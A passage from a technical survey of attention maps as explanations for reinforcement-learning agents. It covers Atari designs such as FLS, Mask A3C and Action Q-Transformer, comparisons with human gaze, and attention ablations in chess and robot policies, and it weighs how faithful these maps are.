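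Yang and colleagues at Oxford designed one such module, and Nikulin and colleagues at Samsung's AI Center in Moscow designed another. Both compute the mask from only the current stack of four frames, with no query or memory, so the same four frames always give the same mask and no information from earlier frames can bypass it.

### Two ways to compute a mask

*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2018) adds a region-sensitive module to Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines six later improvements. The image network produces the usual 7 by 7 grid of cells with 64 numbers each, and the agent first rescales each cell's vector to length 1. Two layers of 1-by-1 filters, which process each cell separately, then give each cell two raw scores. In five of the eight games, a softmax over the grid turns the scores into weights. In the other three, Breakout, Seaquest and Space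 Invaders, a sigmoid puts each score between 0 and 1 independently of the others.

This produces two maps, $P^1$ and $P^2$. The agent multiplies the grid $I$ by each map and adds the two results, which is the same as multiplying it once by their sum:

$$F_{i,j,c} = (P^1_{i,j} + P^2_{i,j})\, I_{i,j,c}$$

Yang and colleagues call each map a "gaze" and interpret the two as distinct lines of reasoning. But the layers that choose the action receive only the combined grid, so their output can't depend on which gaze highlighted a cell.

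Rescaling every vector to length 1 before masking is an advantage, since the length of each masked vector then equals its brightness on the combined map. In the four-cell example, the dark cell D supplied most of the answer because its value was so large.

The module in Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, known as FLS, produces a single map and leaves out the rescaling. It adds 150,017 parameters to the network, which matches two layers of 3-by-3 filters, the first with 256 output channels and the second with one. If $g(x)_{i,j}$ is the output of these layers for a cell of the feature grid $x$, the mask and the masked grid are

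$$m_{i,j} = \ln\left(1 + e^{g(x)_{i,j}}\right), \qquad y_{i,j,c} = m_{i,j}\, x_{i,j,c}$$

The function on the left is SoftPlus. It turns −5 into 0.007, 0 into 0.69 and 5 into 5.01, so the mask is always positive and has no upper limit. The values don't have to add up to 1, so every cell can be bright at once. When Nikulin and colleagues divided the mask by its sum, the average score fell from 5,421 to 3,409 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 2,440 to 1,161 in Seaquest. In the other four games, the change was small compared with the spread of the scores.

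If all the module's weights are zero, the mask is 0.69 everywhere. The agent can then play exactly as it would without the module if the next layer uses larger weights to compensate. This helps explain why adding FLS lowers the score so little, but it also means an unchanged score is no evidence that the mask affects the agent's play.

### What the next layer can undo

A mask of this kind is a much weaker bottleneck than the weighted sum in DARQN or S3TA. The sum reduces the whole grid to one vector (or four, in S3TA), whereas the masked grid still has 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 numbers, and all of them go on to the next layer. That layer also has a separate weight for every number in every cell. Before its nonlinearity, and leaving out a constant, unit $k$ of the layer computes

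$$h_k = \sum_{i}\sum_{c} W_{k,i,c}\, m_i\, x_{i,c}$$

where $i$ runs over the 49 cells and $c$ over the 64 channels. Suppose the mask for one cell is 0.05 and for another it is 1. If the weights $W_{k,i,c}$ of the first cell are 20 times as large, the two cells affect the unit equally, although one looks nearly black on the map. After a weighted sum, the corresponding formula is

$$h_k = \sum_{c} W_{k,c} \sum_{i} m_i\, x_{i,c}$$

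Here the layer applies the same weights to every cell, so it can't amplify one cell without amplifying all of them. A dark cell can still matter if its vector is large, as D's was, which can also happen in FLS.

The next layer's weights stay fixed after training while the mask changes from frame to frame, so the layer can only compensate for dimming in cells that are dark most of the time. In Seaquest, for example, the oxygen gauge is always in the same place. If the mask always dimmed its cells to 0.05, larger weights could fully restore the gauge, but they could not do the same for a fish that the mask dims only occasionally. Very small mask values are also hard to offset. SoftPlus turns −10 into 0.000045, and canceling that would take weights about 22,000 times as large, which training is unlikely to produce.

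A change in one cell's brightness over time is therefore easier to interpret than a difference between two cells on the same frame. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, also multiplied feature grids by masks, but set every mask value below 0.1 to zero so that no information could leak through dim cells. Applying the same cutoff to FLS and the region-sensitive module would directly test whether information leaks through their dim cells, like the threshold test on S3TA. Both groups released their code, but neither paper reports such a test.

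### The price of a sharp map

Nikulin and colleagues trained their agents with PPO on six games, using five random seeds per game and 50 million steps per agent, then ran each trained agent for 8,192 episodes. Their main design, Sparse FLS, adds the module to the standard image network. A second design, Dense FLS, has smaller receptive fields and strides, so each grid cell covers a smaller part of the screen and the map is sharper. Its grid is so large that the agent fits in GPU memory only if it sums the masked vectors over the grid. To isolate the effect of summing, they also trained a version of Sparse FLS that sums the vectors.

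They compared these designs with the standard network, with the region-sensitive module, and with DARQN's attention step without its memory.

| Agent | Beam Rider | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 6,949 | 618 | 3,808 | 4,874 | 1,920 | 3,867 |
| Sparse FLS | 6,634 | 624 | 5,094 | 5,421 | 2,440 | 9,359 |
| Sparse FLS, summed | 3,356 | 520 | 1,917 | 4,317 | 1,150 | 1,847 |
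| Dense FLS, summed | 866 | 532 | 2,114 | 4,977 | 1,368 | 1,549 |
| Region-sensitive module | 583 | 605 | 3,851 | 3,943 | 1,670 | 2,562 |
| DARQN's attention, no memory | 701 | 601 | 2,182 | 3,111 | 1,453 | 2,096 |

Sparse FLS scored about as well as the standard network or better. Its lead in Space Invaders is uncertain. The standard deviation there (13,230) is larger than the average, so a minority of very high scores accounts for much of that average. Dense FLS did worse than the standard network in five of the six games.

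The results from Nikulin and colleagues suggest that most of the loss in score comes from the sum, although they present it as a trade-off between good play and clear attention maps. Sparse FLS also lost points in every game when they added the sum, and Dense FLS scored higher than this summed version in four of the six games. The finer grid itself seemed to lower the score much only in Beam Rider. An agent with a sharp map that also keeps the layout might therefore play well, but it would need more memory than they had.

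They suspect that the loss of position information lowered performance, and they mention Mott and colleagues' position codes as a possible remedy but did not try them. The sum also removes 1.57 million of the agent's 1.84 million parameters, so the smaller network could be partly responsible for the lower performance.

The last row of the table shows that the weighted sum, which looked like a probable cause of DARQN's poor Breakout score of 11 points, doesn't prevent an agent from playing the game well. The same attention step without memory scored 601, almost as much as the standard network. That agent had ten times as many training steps as DARQN, a stack of four frames and a different training algorithm, so the weighted sum may still make the game slower to learn.

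The region-sensitive module did much worse with PPO than it had with Rainbow in Yang and colleagues' experiments. In Beam Rider, it raised Rainbow's score from 17,657 to 26,722, but PPO scored 583 with the module and 6,949 with the standard network. Whether a mask improves or harms play evidently depends on the agent it is added to. Yang and colleagues report gains in seven of eight games, the largest being 555% in Space Invaders. That gain is relative to their own rerun of Rainbow, which scored 3,001. The published Rainbow agent had scored 18,789, and the gain over that score is 5%.

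### From a mask to a picture

Both groups had to turn a 7-by-7 mask into an image. Yang and colleagues found that simply stretching the mask over the frame locates objects very inaccurately, because the receptive fields are so large.

They took the cell with the highest raw score on each map, calculated how strongly each pixel affects that score, and kept only the pixels with a large effect. They also tried a soft version, but chose the sharp-edged one because it was clearer and more intuitive. Saulières describes it as the most user-friendly of the three options. The result is a post hoc saliency map of the mask. It shows which pixels made a cell bright, but not whether the cell's contents changed the action.

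Yang and colleagues go further in interpreting the agent's two gazes in Enduro, where the player has to overtake a set number of cars each day and earns nothing more after that. One gaze follows the player's car and the other usually covers the cars ahead. When 13 cars remain, the second gaze moves to the counter at the bottom of the screen. After the target is met, both gazes settle on the flags that mark success, and the agent stops driving. Shortly before the next day begins, one gaze moves to the mountains and the sky, and the agent accelerates. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agent recognises the flags as a sign that no reward is coming, and the colours of dawn as a sign that it soon will.

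This account is plausible and would be easy to test by erasing the flags from the frames or pasting them in during a race, but Yang and colleagues report neither experiment. They did notice that the agent's driving stays the same when the gaze moves to the counter. The counter may matter only to the agent's prediction of future reward, which is about to drop.

Nikulin and colleagues draw each cell's whole receptive field, with a brightness proportional to the mask, and add up the overlapping squares. This shows more accurately how much of the frame a cell depends on, but it makes the centre of the screen look brighter than the edges. In the Sparse design, a pixel near the middle of the frame lies in the receptive fields of up to 25 cells and a corner pixel lies in only one, so a uniform mask would produce a picture up to 25 times as bright in the middle as in the corners. Comparisons of these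 pictures with human gaze have to allow for this, because people's gaze isn't spread evenly over the screen either.

### Where people look

*Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments* (2016) added soft attention to a deep Q-network and made an early comparison between an Atari agent's attention and human judgement. Three people, none of them expert players, practised five games, then watched videos of the agent playing at five frames per second and clicked where they thought a player should look. The study did not use eye tracking. The paper compares the clicks with the agent's maps and with two older methods that predict gaze from features such as colour, contrast and motion, without information about the task.

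The agent's maps did better than both older methods in four of the five games. The paper claims they did better in all five, but by its own figures one of the older methods was ahead on both measures in Phoenix. In the other four games the older methods were close to chance, so beating them was not difficult. The clicks record where people thought one should look, so the comparison measures only how plausible the maps are.

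*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) later provided much better data, recording four amateur players' eye movements over 117 hours and 20 games. The eye tracker took 1,000 samples per second, with an average error below 1% of the screen's size. The game paused on every frame until the player pressed a key, or ran at 20 frames per second while the player held a key down. At the normal speed of 60 frames per second, a player reacts about 17 frames after an event, so the recorded gaze and action would often belong to an earlier frame. The slower play also gave players time to look at everything they wanted to, and they averaged 440 points in Breakout, where the usual human reference is 30.5.

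Nikulin and colleagues compared their agents' attention maps with recorded human gaze on three measures, using an earlier release of the gaze data that covered 44 hours of play from 16 games.

**Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS)** rescales the map so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, then takes the average value at the pixels where people looked:

$$\text{NSS} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} f_{i,j}\, \hat{s}_{i,j}}{\sum_{i,j} f_{i,j}}$$

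Here $f_{i,j}$ is the number of times the player's gaze rested on pixel $(i,j)$, and $\hat{s}_{i,j}$ is the rescaled map. A score of 1 means the map was one standard deviation brighter than average where people looked, and a score of 0 is expected by chance.

**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** treats the map and the gaze as two probability distributions. After blurring the gaze points and making both maps add up to 1, it computes

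$$D_{KL} = \sum_{i,j} \bar{f}_{i,j} \log \frac{\bar{f}_{i,j}}{\bar{s}_{i,j}}$$

Lower is better. A map that is nearly black where people looked gets a heavy penalty, while extra brightness elsewhere costs much less.

**Shuffled area under the curve (shuffled AUC)** is the probability that the map is brighter at a point where the player looked on this frame than at a point where players looked on some other frame. If players mostly look at the middle of the screen, a map that is always bright in the middle gets a good NSS but a shuffled AUC of about 0.5, which is chance level.

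### No winner, and some scores below chance

Atari-HEAD doesn't include Beam Rider, so the comparison covers five games. Each entry below gives the NSS first and the shuffled AUC second.

| Agent | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARQN's attention, no memory | 1.34 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.60 | 0.33 / 0.50 | 1.90 / 0.68 |
| Region-sensitive module | 0.95 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.55 | 0.94 / 0.63 | 0.96 / 0.63 | 1.78 / 0.68 |
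| Sparse FLS | 0.51 / 0.53 | 1.59 / 0.53 | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.56 / 0.45 | 1.66 / 0.66 |
| Sparse FLS, summed | 0.75 / 0.61 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.29 / 0.49 | 1.57 / 0.66 |
| Dense FLS, summed | 1.39 / 0.70 | 0.63 / 0.58 | −0.14 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.69 | −0.23 / 0.42 |

No single design was best overall. Across the five games and three measures, DARQN's attention and the region-sensitive module each had the best result five times, Dense FLS three times and Sparse FLS twice.

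Nikulin and colleagues write that "all models perform better than random", but five of the 50 table entries are below chance. Dense FLS has a negative NSS in two games and a shuffled AUC of 0.42 in Space Invaders. These values vary a lot between training runs, so they may be due to random variation. The low scores of the two Sparse versions in Seaquest are more consistent. The KL results are also weaker than they look, because the measure has no fixed chance level and the paper doesn't report one. A completely flat map would score at most about 4.4, assuming natural logarithms and a blur applied at full screen size. DARQN's attention in Seaquest (4.42) and the summed Sparse FLS in Enduro (4.75) both score higher than that, which is worse.

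The choice of measure matters for Sparse FLS in Enduro. Its NSS of 1.59 is the best in that game by a wide margin, but its shuffled AUC is 0.53, barely above chance. The map is bright where Enduro players generally look, but contains little information about where they looked on a particular frame. The drawing method may account for part of this, since it brightens the centre regardless of the mask. Scoring a flat mask or an untrained agent the same way would have shown how much.

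Another difficulty is that Nikulin and colleagues ran the agents on recordings of human play. In Seaquest, Atari-HEAD's players averaged 52,774 points, while Sparse FLS averaged 2,440. Many of the recorded frames must therefore come from stages the agent never reached in training, where its map may not represent its normal behaviour.

### Does better play look more human?

In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a network on Atari-HEAD to predict human gaze, then applied it to frames from the agents' own games to avoid the problem of unfamiliar frames. They trained 540 ordinary PPO agents, with no attention step, on six games and made the agents' saliency maps with the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.

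The correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after. During training, this similarity to gaze had an average correlation of 0.81 with the game score. That figure alone proves little, because any two quantities that rise during training are correlated. But the maps' similarity to a simple motion map had a correlation of only 0.40 with score, and when Guo and colleagues compared agents trained with different algorithms, similarity to gaze still correlated with score at 0.63.

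They also varied the discount factor, which sets how much future reward counts compared with immediate reward. Agents with a factor of 0.9 had the most human-like maps. In Breakout, their maps highlighted mainly the ball, while the maps of agents with a factor of 0.9999 highlighted the number of lives left, which matters only in the long run. People rarely look at the lives counter because they can remember what it showed.

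The comparison with gaze suggested two kinds of mistake on frames from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with few rewards, the maps were less human-like on these frames than at other times, which Guo and colleagues read as a failure to detect the danger. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like on these frames, so the agent seemed to detect the right objects but still choose the wrong move.

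The built-in maps fit this pattern less well. In Ms. Pac-Man, the two agents with the best NSS, DARQN and the one with the region-sensitive module, had the two lowest game scores of the five. With five agents this could be chance, or built-in masks may be a less accurate guide than blur maps to what an agent relies on. Comparing a mask with the blur map of the same agent would help to settle this.

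### What a match with gaze can show

Guo and colleagues make a good case for human gaze as a standard. Without one, researchers can only judge by eye whether saliency maps make sense, and it is easy to think of a reason for a bright spot. Gaze data allow a numerical comparison, and they come from people who had no stake in the agent's design. Skilled players also look at things that matter. Guo and colleagues assume that features people look at are important, but that other features can be important too, since people also attend to things in peripheral vision or memory. They therefore prefer KL divergence, which mainly penalises an agent for missing what people looked at.

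All of this concerns what is important in the game, but a map is faithful if it shows what the agent uses. A map's similarity to human gaze depends on both how closely the map reflects the agent and how closely the agent's use of the screen resembles a person's, so neither a high score nor a low one settles whether the map is faithful. Guo and colleagues could use gaze to learn about their agents because they had independent grounds for trusting their maps. The blur method they used measures how much the agent's output changes. Nobody had established such grounds for the masks, and Nikulin and colleagues used gaze to judge the masks.

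Guo and colleagues describe similar limits to their method. They recommend using differences between the agent's map and human gaze to form hypotheses, then testing these by changing the game state, as Atrey and colleagues did. Gaze would also be useful in this way for FLS. If the mask were dark on an enemy that players always look at, erasing the enemy would show whether the agent ignored it or the map was wrong.

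Krauss and Yairi tested whether gaze covers everything a player needs. They built one kind of mask from the gaze recorded over the last three seconds. They built another from the players' actions, by training a network to keep only the features that helped predict the next move. With 16% of the grid left visible, the action-based masks predicted human moves better than the gaze masks, as expected, since they were trained to do so.

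Krauss and Yairi also trained new agents on grids covered by these masks. Agents with the action-based masks played about as well as agents without a mask, or slightly better, whereas agents with the gaze masks did poorly in every game. They used only three runs per agent and hid everything outside the mask completely, and they note that a softer use of gaze might work better. Still, human players evidently use information from places they aren't looking at, and an agent without a human's memory would need it even more.

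A faithful map of a strong agent should therefore be broader than a map of human gaze. Krauss and Yairi's results are consistent with this, although with wide uncertainty. Hiding most of the grid made trained agents' moves harder to predict, and the effect was about twice as large as for human moves. NSS would penalize a broader map for its extra bright areas much more than KL divergence would. An agent's map could thus score lower on NSS because it correctly shows that the agent relies on more of the screen than a person looks at.

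## Separate maps for the policy, the value estimate and each action

In S3TA and FLS, the attention step feeds both the policy and the value estimate, so a bright cell may matter to either one. S3TA's four heads looked specialised in some games, but the design didn't assign heads to outputs, so observers had to guess at their roles. Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each output its own mask. Their method, Mask A3C, adds these masks to A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and update a shared network. A journal version, *Mask-Attention A3C*, followed in 2024.

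### A mask for each branch

Mask A3C takes in a greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels. Three convolutional layers and a convolutional LSTM produce a feature grid that the policy and the value estimate share, and the network then splits into two branches. Each branch applies one more convolutional layer, which gives a grid $F$ with 32 numbers per cell. It also applies a 1-by-1 filter and a sigmoid, which give a mask $M$ with one number between 0 and 1 per cell. The branch then multiplies the two:

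$$F'_p = F_p \cdot M_p \qquad F'_v = F_v \cdot M_v$$

One fully connected layer turns $F'_p$ into action probabilities, and another turns $F'_v$ into the value estimate.

Each mask therefore belongs to a known output. After training, the agent chooses its moves from the policy branch alone, and nothing from the value branch feeds back into the rest of the network, so changing the value mask would not change how the agent plays. The policy mask is more relevant to behaviour, but the next layer can amplify its dim cells, as in FLS, and the convolutional LSTM below it can bring in information from earlier frames, as in S3TA.

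The policy and value masks look different in the published examples. In Ms. Pac-Man, the policy mask is bright around Pac-Man, or on leftover pellets that Pac-Man then goes to eat. The value mask covers the whole screen at the start and shrinks as the pellets disappear and the value estimate falls. In Space Invaders, the value mask covers all the invaders and shrinks as their number falls. This makes sense, since future reward depends on everything the agent can still eat or shoot, while the next move usually depends on a few things nearby.

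### Scores against the unmasked agent

Itaya and colleagues trained four versions for 100 million steps on six games. The unmasked version has the same network, including the convolutional LSTM, so this comparison is cleaner than the one for S3TA. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes.

| Game | No mask | Policy mask only | Value mask only | Both masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 662.0 | 595.8 | 606.9 | 640.0 |
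| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,573.3 | 4,833.8 | 4,044.5 | 5,314.1 |
| Space Invaders | 18,531.8 | 19,102.8 | 18,537.8 | 19,212.5 |
| Beam Rider | 28,341.1 | 28,495.3 | 28,205.7 | 27,671.1 |
| Fishing Derby | 32.1 | 37.5 | 36.1 | 34.3 |
| Seaquest | 2,728.2 | 2,784.0 | 2,786.4 | 6,701.9 |

The masks lower scores only slightly, and they produce a large gain only in Seaquest. Only the agent with both masks learned to surface for oxygen there, which Itaya and colleagues attribute to the masks emphasising the oxygen gauge. But each reported score comes from the best of five training runs, so a single lucky run could account for the gain. The agents with one mask could also have emphasised the gauge, but they didn't learn to surface.

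### Playing with the mask inverted

Itaya and colleagues then tested whether the policy mask matters to play. They took the trained agents, replaced the policy mask with

$$M_{\text{inverse}} = 1 - M$$

and let them play another 100 episodes. Bright cells became dark and dark cells became bright. The table shows the agent with both masks. The last column, calculated from the average scores, gives the part of its lead over random play that it kept.

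| Game | Normal | Inverted | Random play | Lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 | −1% |
| Space Invaders | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 | 1% |
| Beam Rider | 27,671.1 | 2,063.9 | 356.5 | 6% |
| Fishing Derby | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 | 14% |
| Seaquest | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 | 3% |

The agent with only a policy mask collapsed in the same way. (The paper also reports a 99% drop for Fishing Derby, but this doesn't match the agent's scores, which fell from positive to heavily negative.) Itaya and colleagues conclude that the policy mask marks areas useful for getting a high score.

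The experiment shows that the policy depends on the mask, something that remained uncertain for FLS and the region-sensitive module. But inverting the mask would also badly hurt the play of agents whose maps are uninformative or misleading. Suppose the mask is 0.9 everywhere and so contains no information about location. Inverting it gives 0.1 everywhere, and the inputs to the last layer shrink to a ninth. If two actions had raw outputs of 6 and 0, the first now has about 0.67, and its probability falls from 0.998 to 0.66. An agent that samples its moves from these probabilities would play much worse.

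Inverting a misleading map would also make the score collapse. For example, a map might always dim the oxygen gauge to 0.05 while the next layer restores the gauge's full influence. Inversion would raise the gauge's mask value to 0.95, making its effect on the policy 19 times what it was in training.

More informative tests would change one thing at a time. Setting only the dark cells to zero, as in the threshold test on S3TA, and then only the bright ones would show which the agent needs. Using the mask from a different frame would keep the values in their usual range but put them in the wrong places. Itaya and colleagues published their code, so these tests should be fairly easy to run.

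### A full oxygen gauge

Their last experiment changed the picture instead of the mask. In Seaquest, they put a fish back on the screen just after the agent destroyed it. Both masks became bright on the fish, and the agent, which was moving right, attacked it a frame later. They also pasted in a full oxygen gauge while the submarine was rising to refill. The submarine kept rising for two frames and then went back down. This is good evidence that the agent uses the gauge, although they describe only one sequence.

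The two maps also differ on the same frame in this sequence. In the first frame with the full gauge, the policy mask was already dark over the gauge, but the value mask took two more frames to cover all of it. Itaya and colleagues infer that the policy mask shows what matters to the current action, while the value mask reflects the game over time.

The timing doesn't fit that reading well, because the submarine turned round two frames after the policy mask changed. The gauge also seems to have affected the action while the policy mask was dark on it. The memory below the mask could explain this, or the darkness itself could have been the signal. With a multiplied mask, a cell can influence the action by going dark, because a mask value of zero sends 32 zeros to the next layer, which can learn to treat them as meaning "no need to surface".

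### One query per action

A policy mask still doesn't distinguish between actions. It may be bright on an enemy because the enemy is a reason to fire, or because it is a reason not to move left. Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), in *Action Q-Transformer*, gave every action its own map. Their agent, AQT, builds on Rainbow and, like it, splits each Q-value into the value of the present state, $V$, and an advantage for each of the $n$ actions:

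$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + Adv(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} Adv(s,a')$$

Suppose $V$ is 5 and the advantages of four actions are 2, 0, 1 and 1. Subtracting the average advantage, 1, from each and adding $V$ gives Q-values of 6, 4, 5 and 5, so the agent takes the first action. If $V$ rises to 50, every Q-value rises by 45 and the choice stays the same. If every advantage rises by 3, the Q-values don't change. Only differences between the advantages affect the choice. This addresses a problem with DARQN, where a cell could get a large weight by raising all the Q-values equally.

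AQT computes $V$ from the output of its encoder and each action's advantage from the output of its decoder. A convolutional network produces the usual grid of 49 cells, and the encoder applies self-attention, in which every cell has a query and takes in a weighted blend of all the cells. The decoder starts from one learned query per action, four in Breakout and 18 in Seaquest. Each query scores the 49 cells of the encoder's output, and softmax turns the scores into that action's map. Layers shared by all the actions then turn each action's weighted sum of the cells into an advantage.

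Within the decoder, information from the screen can reach an action's advantage only through the weighted sum. The query also bypasses the attention step through a shortcut connection, but it is the same on every frame, so it can only make an action more or less attractive in general.

On its own, AQT beat Rainbow in games such as Breakout and Bowling and did worse in others, including Seaquest and Fishing Derby. Itaya and colleagues then added a training signal that pulled AQT's Q-values towards those of a trained Rainbow agent and faded out over the first 25 million of 50 million steps. This version beat Rainbow in Seaquest, Fishing Derby and Beam Rider, but did worse than plain AQT in Breakout.

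In one Breakout frame, the map for "Right" is bright to the right of the paddle and the map for "Left" is bright to its left, which Itaya and colleagues interpret as awareness of where each action leads. In Seaquest, they also conclude that the fish lie in the direction of travel, but they describe the "UpRight" map as bright on a fish at the upper left and the "DownRight" map as bright on a fish at the lower left, so only the vertical direction matches. The description may be a mistake, or the submarine may have been moving level with a fish before shooting it, since it next fired to the left.

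They report no test that changed the maps or the screen. Breakout allows a simple check, because "Fire" has the same effect there as "Noop", which does nothing. If the maps show what each action would lead to, the maps for these two actions should be nearly identical. The difference between them would indicate how much the maps for "Left" and "Right" must differ before the difference is meaningful.

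### What mixing does to the map

The decoder attends to the encoder's output, in which every cell already contains information from other cells. Overlaying the decoder's weights on the screen does not show this mixing. Suppose there are only three cells, showing the ball, the paddle and a wall. Each row of the table gives the sources of one cell's content after the encoder.

| Cell after the encoder | From ball | From paddle | From wall | Weight for "Right" |
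|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Paddle | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Wall | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The map for "Right" gives the paddle a weight of 0.8. But the ball supplies 0.57 of the action's input (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the paddle only 0.26. The calculation leaves out the sizes of the vectors and the encoder's other layers, which can change these shares.

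The decoder also works from the encoder's output, so the encoder map isn't purely a map of the state's value either. An encoder weight can affect the choice of action, even though $V$ can't.

### Cutting one attention weight in a chess network

Researchers have run stricter tests on larger transformer policies, such as the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which learned from games against itself. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a unit, so one attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per position. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) identified heads that seem to pass information about later moves back to the first one. In 60% of puzzles, targeted cuts to such heads reduced the log-odds of the network's top move by at least 1.5, which divides the odds by at least about 4.5. Cutting at a random square had little effect.

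Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied this method to 8,648 puzzles that the network solves in its middle layers but gets wrong in its final output. In one head, they set to zero the single weight that links the square where the solution's third move lands to the square where its first move lands. In 61.6% of the puzzles, this affected the correct move's odds more than removing the other 4,095 weights together. In one example, the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

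This is strong evidence that one weight does what it appears to do. However, the weight was chosen using the known solution of each puzzle, so the test doesn't show that bright weights matter in general. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that the same head's role varies considerably between types of puzzle.

The network also plays the wrong move in all these puzzles. In 63.4% of them, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, but the final feed-forward layer, which has no attention weights, replaced it. An attention map can therefore be faithful for a move the network considers without explaining the move it plays.

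### Robots with the camera route blocked

Vision-language-action models are robot policies built on large networks that process images and text. They learn mainly from recorded robot movements instead of rewards, but researchers present their attention maps in much the same way. *WorldGuide* (2026), for example, infers "strong immunity to visual distractor noise" from pictures that show little attention on the background.

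In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the attention shown in such pictures by blocking all attention from the action units to the image in two models, π0.5 and OpenVLA. They ran 200 simulated episodes on each of four sets of tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Blocked attention | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
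| π0.5 | Action to image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | Action to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA | Between image and prompt text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When Shi and colleagues blocked attention from OpenVLA's action units to the image, the robot still completed 44% of the Spatial tasks, even though its attention map would be blank. The most likely explanation is that the prompt-text units had already taken in information from the image, and the action units got it from them. When the researchers instead blocked attention from the text units to the image, success fell to zero, even though the action units could still attend to the image directly. Some of the 44% could come from memorised movements. Blocking both routes also gave zero, but this doesn't rule out memorisation, because blocking the text route alone had the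 same effect.

The damage depended on which attention route was blocked. Blocking attention to the instruction lowered π0.5's performance by only 1.3 points on average, and blocking a line-break symbol lowered OpenVLA's by 0.4. Shi and colleagues also compared the maps with the relevant regions in the simulator. OpenVLA had a hit rate of 96% and π0.5 had 63%, although other measures of overlap were about level. OpenVLA nonetheless depended less on the route the map shows.

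Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Magnitude*, tested whether the patches that receive the most attention are the most useful. They ranked patches by attention, much as AttentionAgent does, and kept 45 of 256 in the CogACT robot policy, choosing either the highest-ranked patches or a group ranked below them. In a task of moving one object near another, the highest-ranked patches gave 80% success and the lower-ranked group 73.75%. In a drawer task, the lower-ranked group reached 77.31%, well above the highest-ranked patches and 4.61 points above the full set. Within the same model, attention rank therefore identified the more useful group in one task but not in the other.

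The layer an attention map comes from also matters. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) studied MolmoBot, whose action module attends to the main network at 36 layers. A version trained with only layers 23 to 25 connected succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 episodes, against 46.9% for the original. After further training with a single layer connected, the original model reached 44.5% with layer 24 and 17.8% with layer 12. An attention map averaged over all 36 layers would therefore consist mostly of weights that a policy can do without.

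## A 2025 design that aligns the map with the pixels

To interpret a map that an agent computes on a convolutional grid, readers need to know where on the frame each weight belongs, which is a more basic question than which route the information took. Pham and Cangelosi found that the bright areas in S3TA's maps were displaced from the objects they seemed to mark, and attributed this to the convolutional network underneath. They built the Interpretable Feature Extractor (IFE), an image network for Atari agents, so that each weight on the map would cover exactly the pixels it applies to.

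### Where a grid cell lands on the frame

The usual Atari network produces 49 attention weights for an 84-by-84 frame. Most researchers draw them by stretching the 7-by-7 map over the frame, which gives every cell an equal tile. But the cells' receptive fields overlap and are much larger than these tiles, and their centres are closer together than the tiles' centres.

Take a filter $L$ pixels wide that moves in steps of $S$ across a frame $W_I$ pixels wide. Cell number $m$, counting from 0, depends on the $L$ pixels that start at pixel $mS$. After stretching, the same cell covers a narrower strip that starts somewhere else. For a point $l_x$ pixels into the cell's receptive field, Pham and Cangelosi give a formula for the horizontal distance between its true position and its position in the drawing. It is easier to read with the ratio $r = W_I/(W_I - L + S)$, which is the width of a cell's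 tile in the drawing divided by the step $S$:

$$D_x = (1-r)\,mS + \left(1-\frac{rS}{L}\right) l_x$$

The vertical formula has the same form. It also works for a stack of layers that add no border to the image, with $L$ as the combined receptive field and $S$ as the combined step.

In the usual Atari network, $W_I$ is 84, $L$ is 36 and $S$ is 8, so $r$ is 1.5 and the formula becomes $D_x = -4m + \tfrac{2}{3}l_x$. Setting $l_x$ to 18 gives the shift at the centre of each receptive field.

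| Cell | Pixels it depends on | Pixels it covers in the drawing | Shift of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–35 | 0–11 | 12 to the left |
| 1 | 8–43 | 12–23 | 8 to the left |
| 2 | 16–51 | 24–35 | 4 to the left |
| 3 | 24–59 | 36–47 | none |
| 4 | 32–67 | 48–59 | 4 to the right |
| 5 | 40–75 | 60–71 | 8 to the right |
| 6 | 48–83 | 72–83 | 12 to the right |

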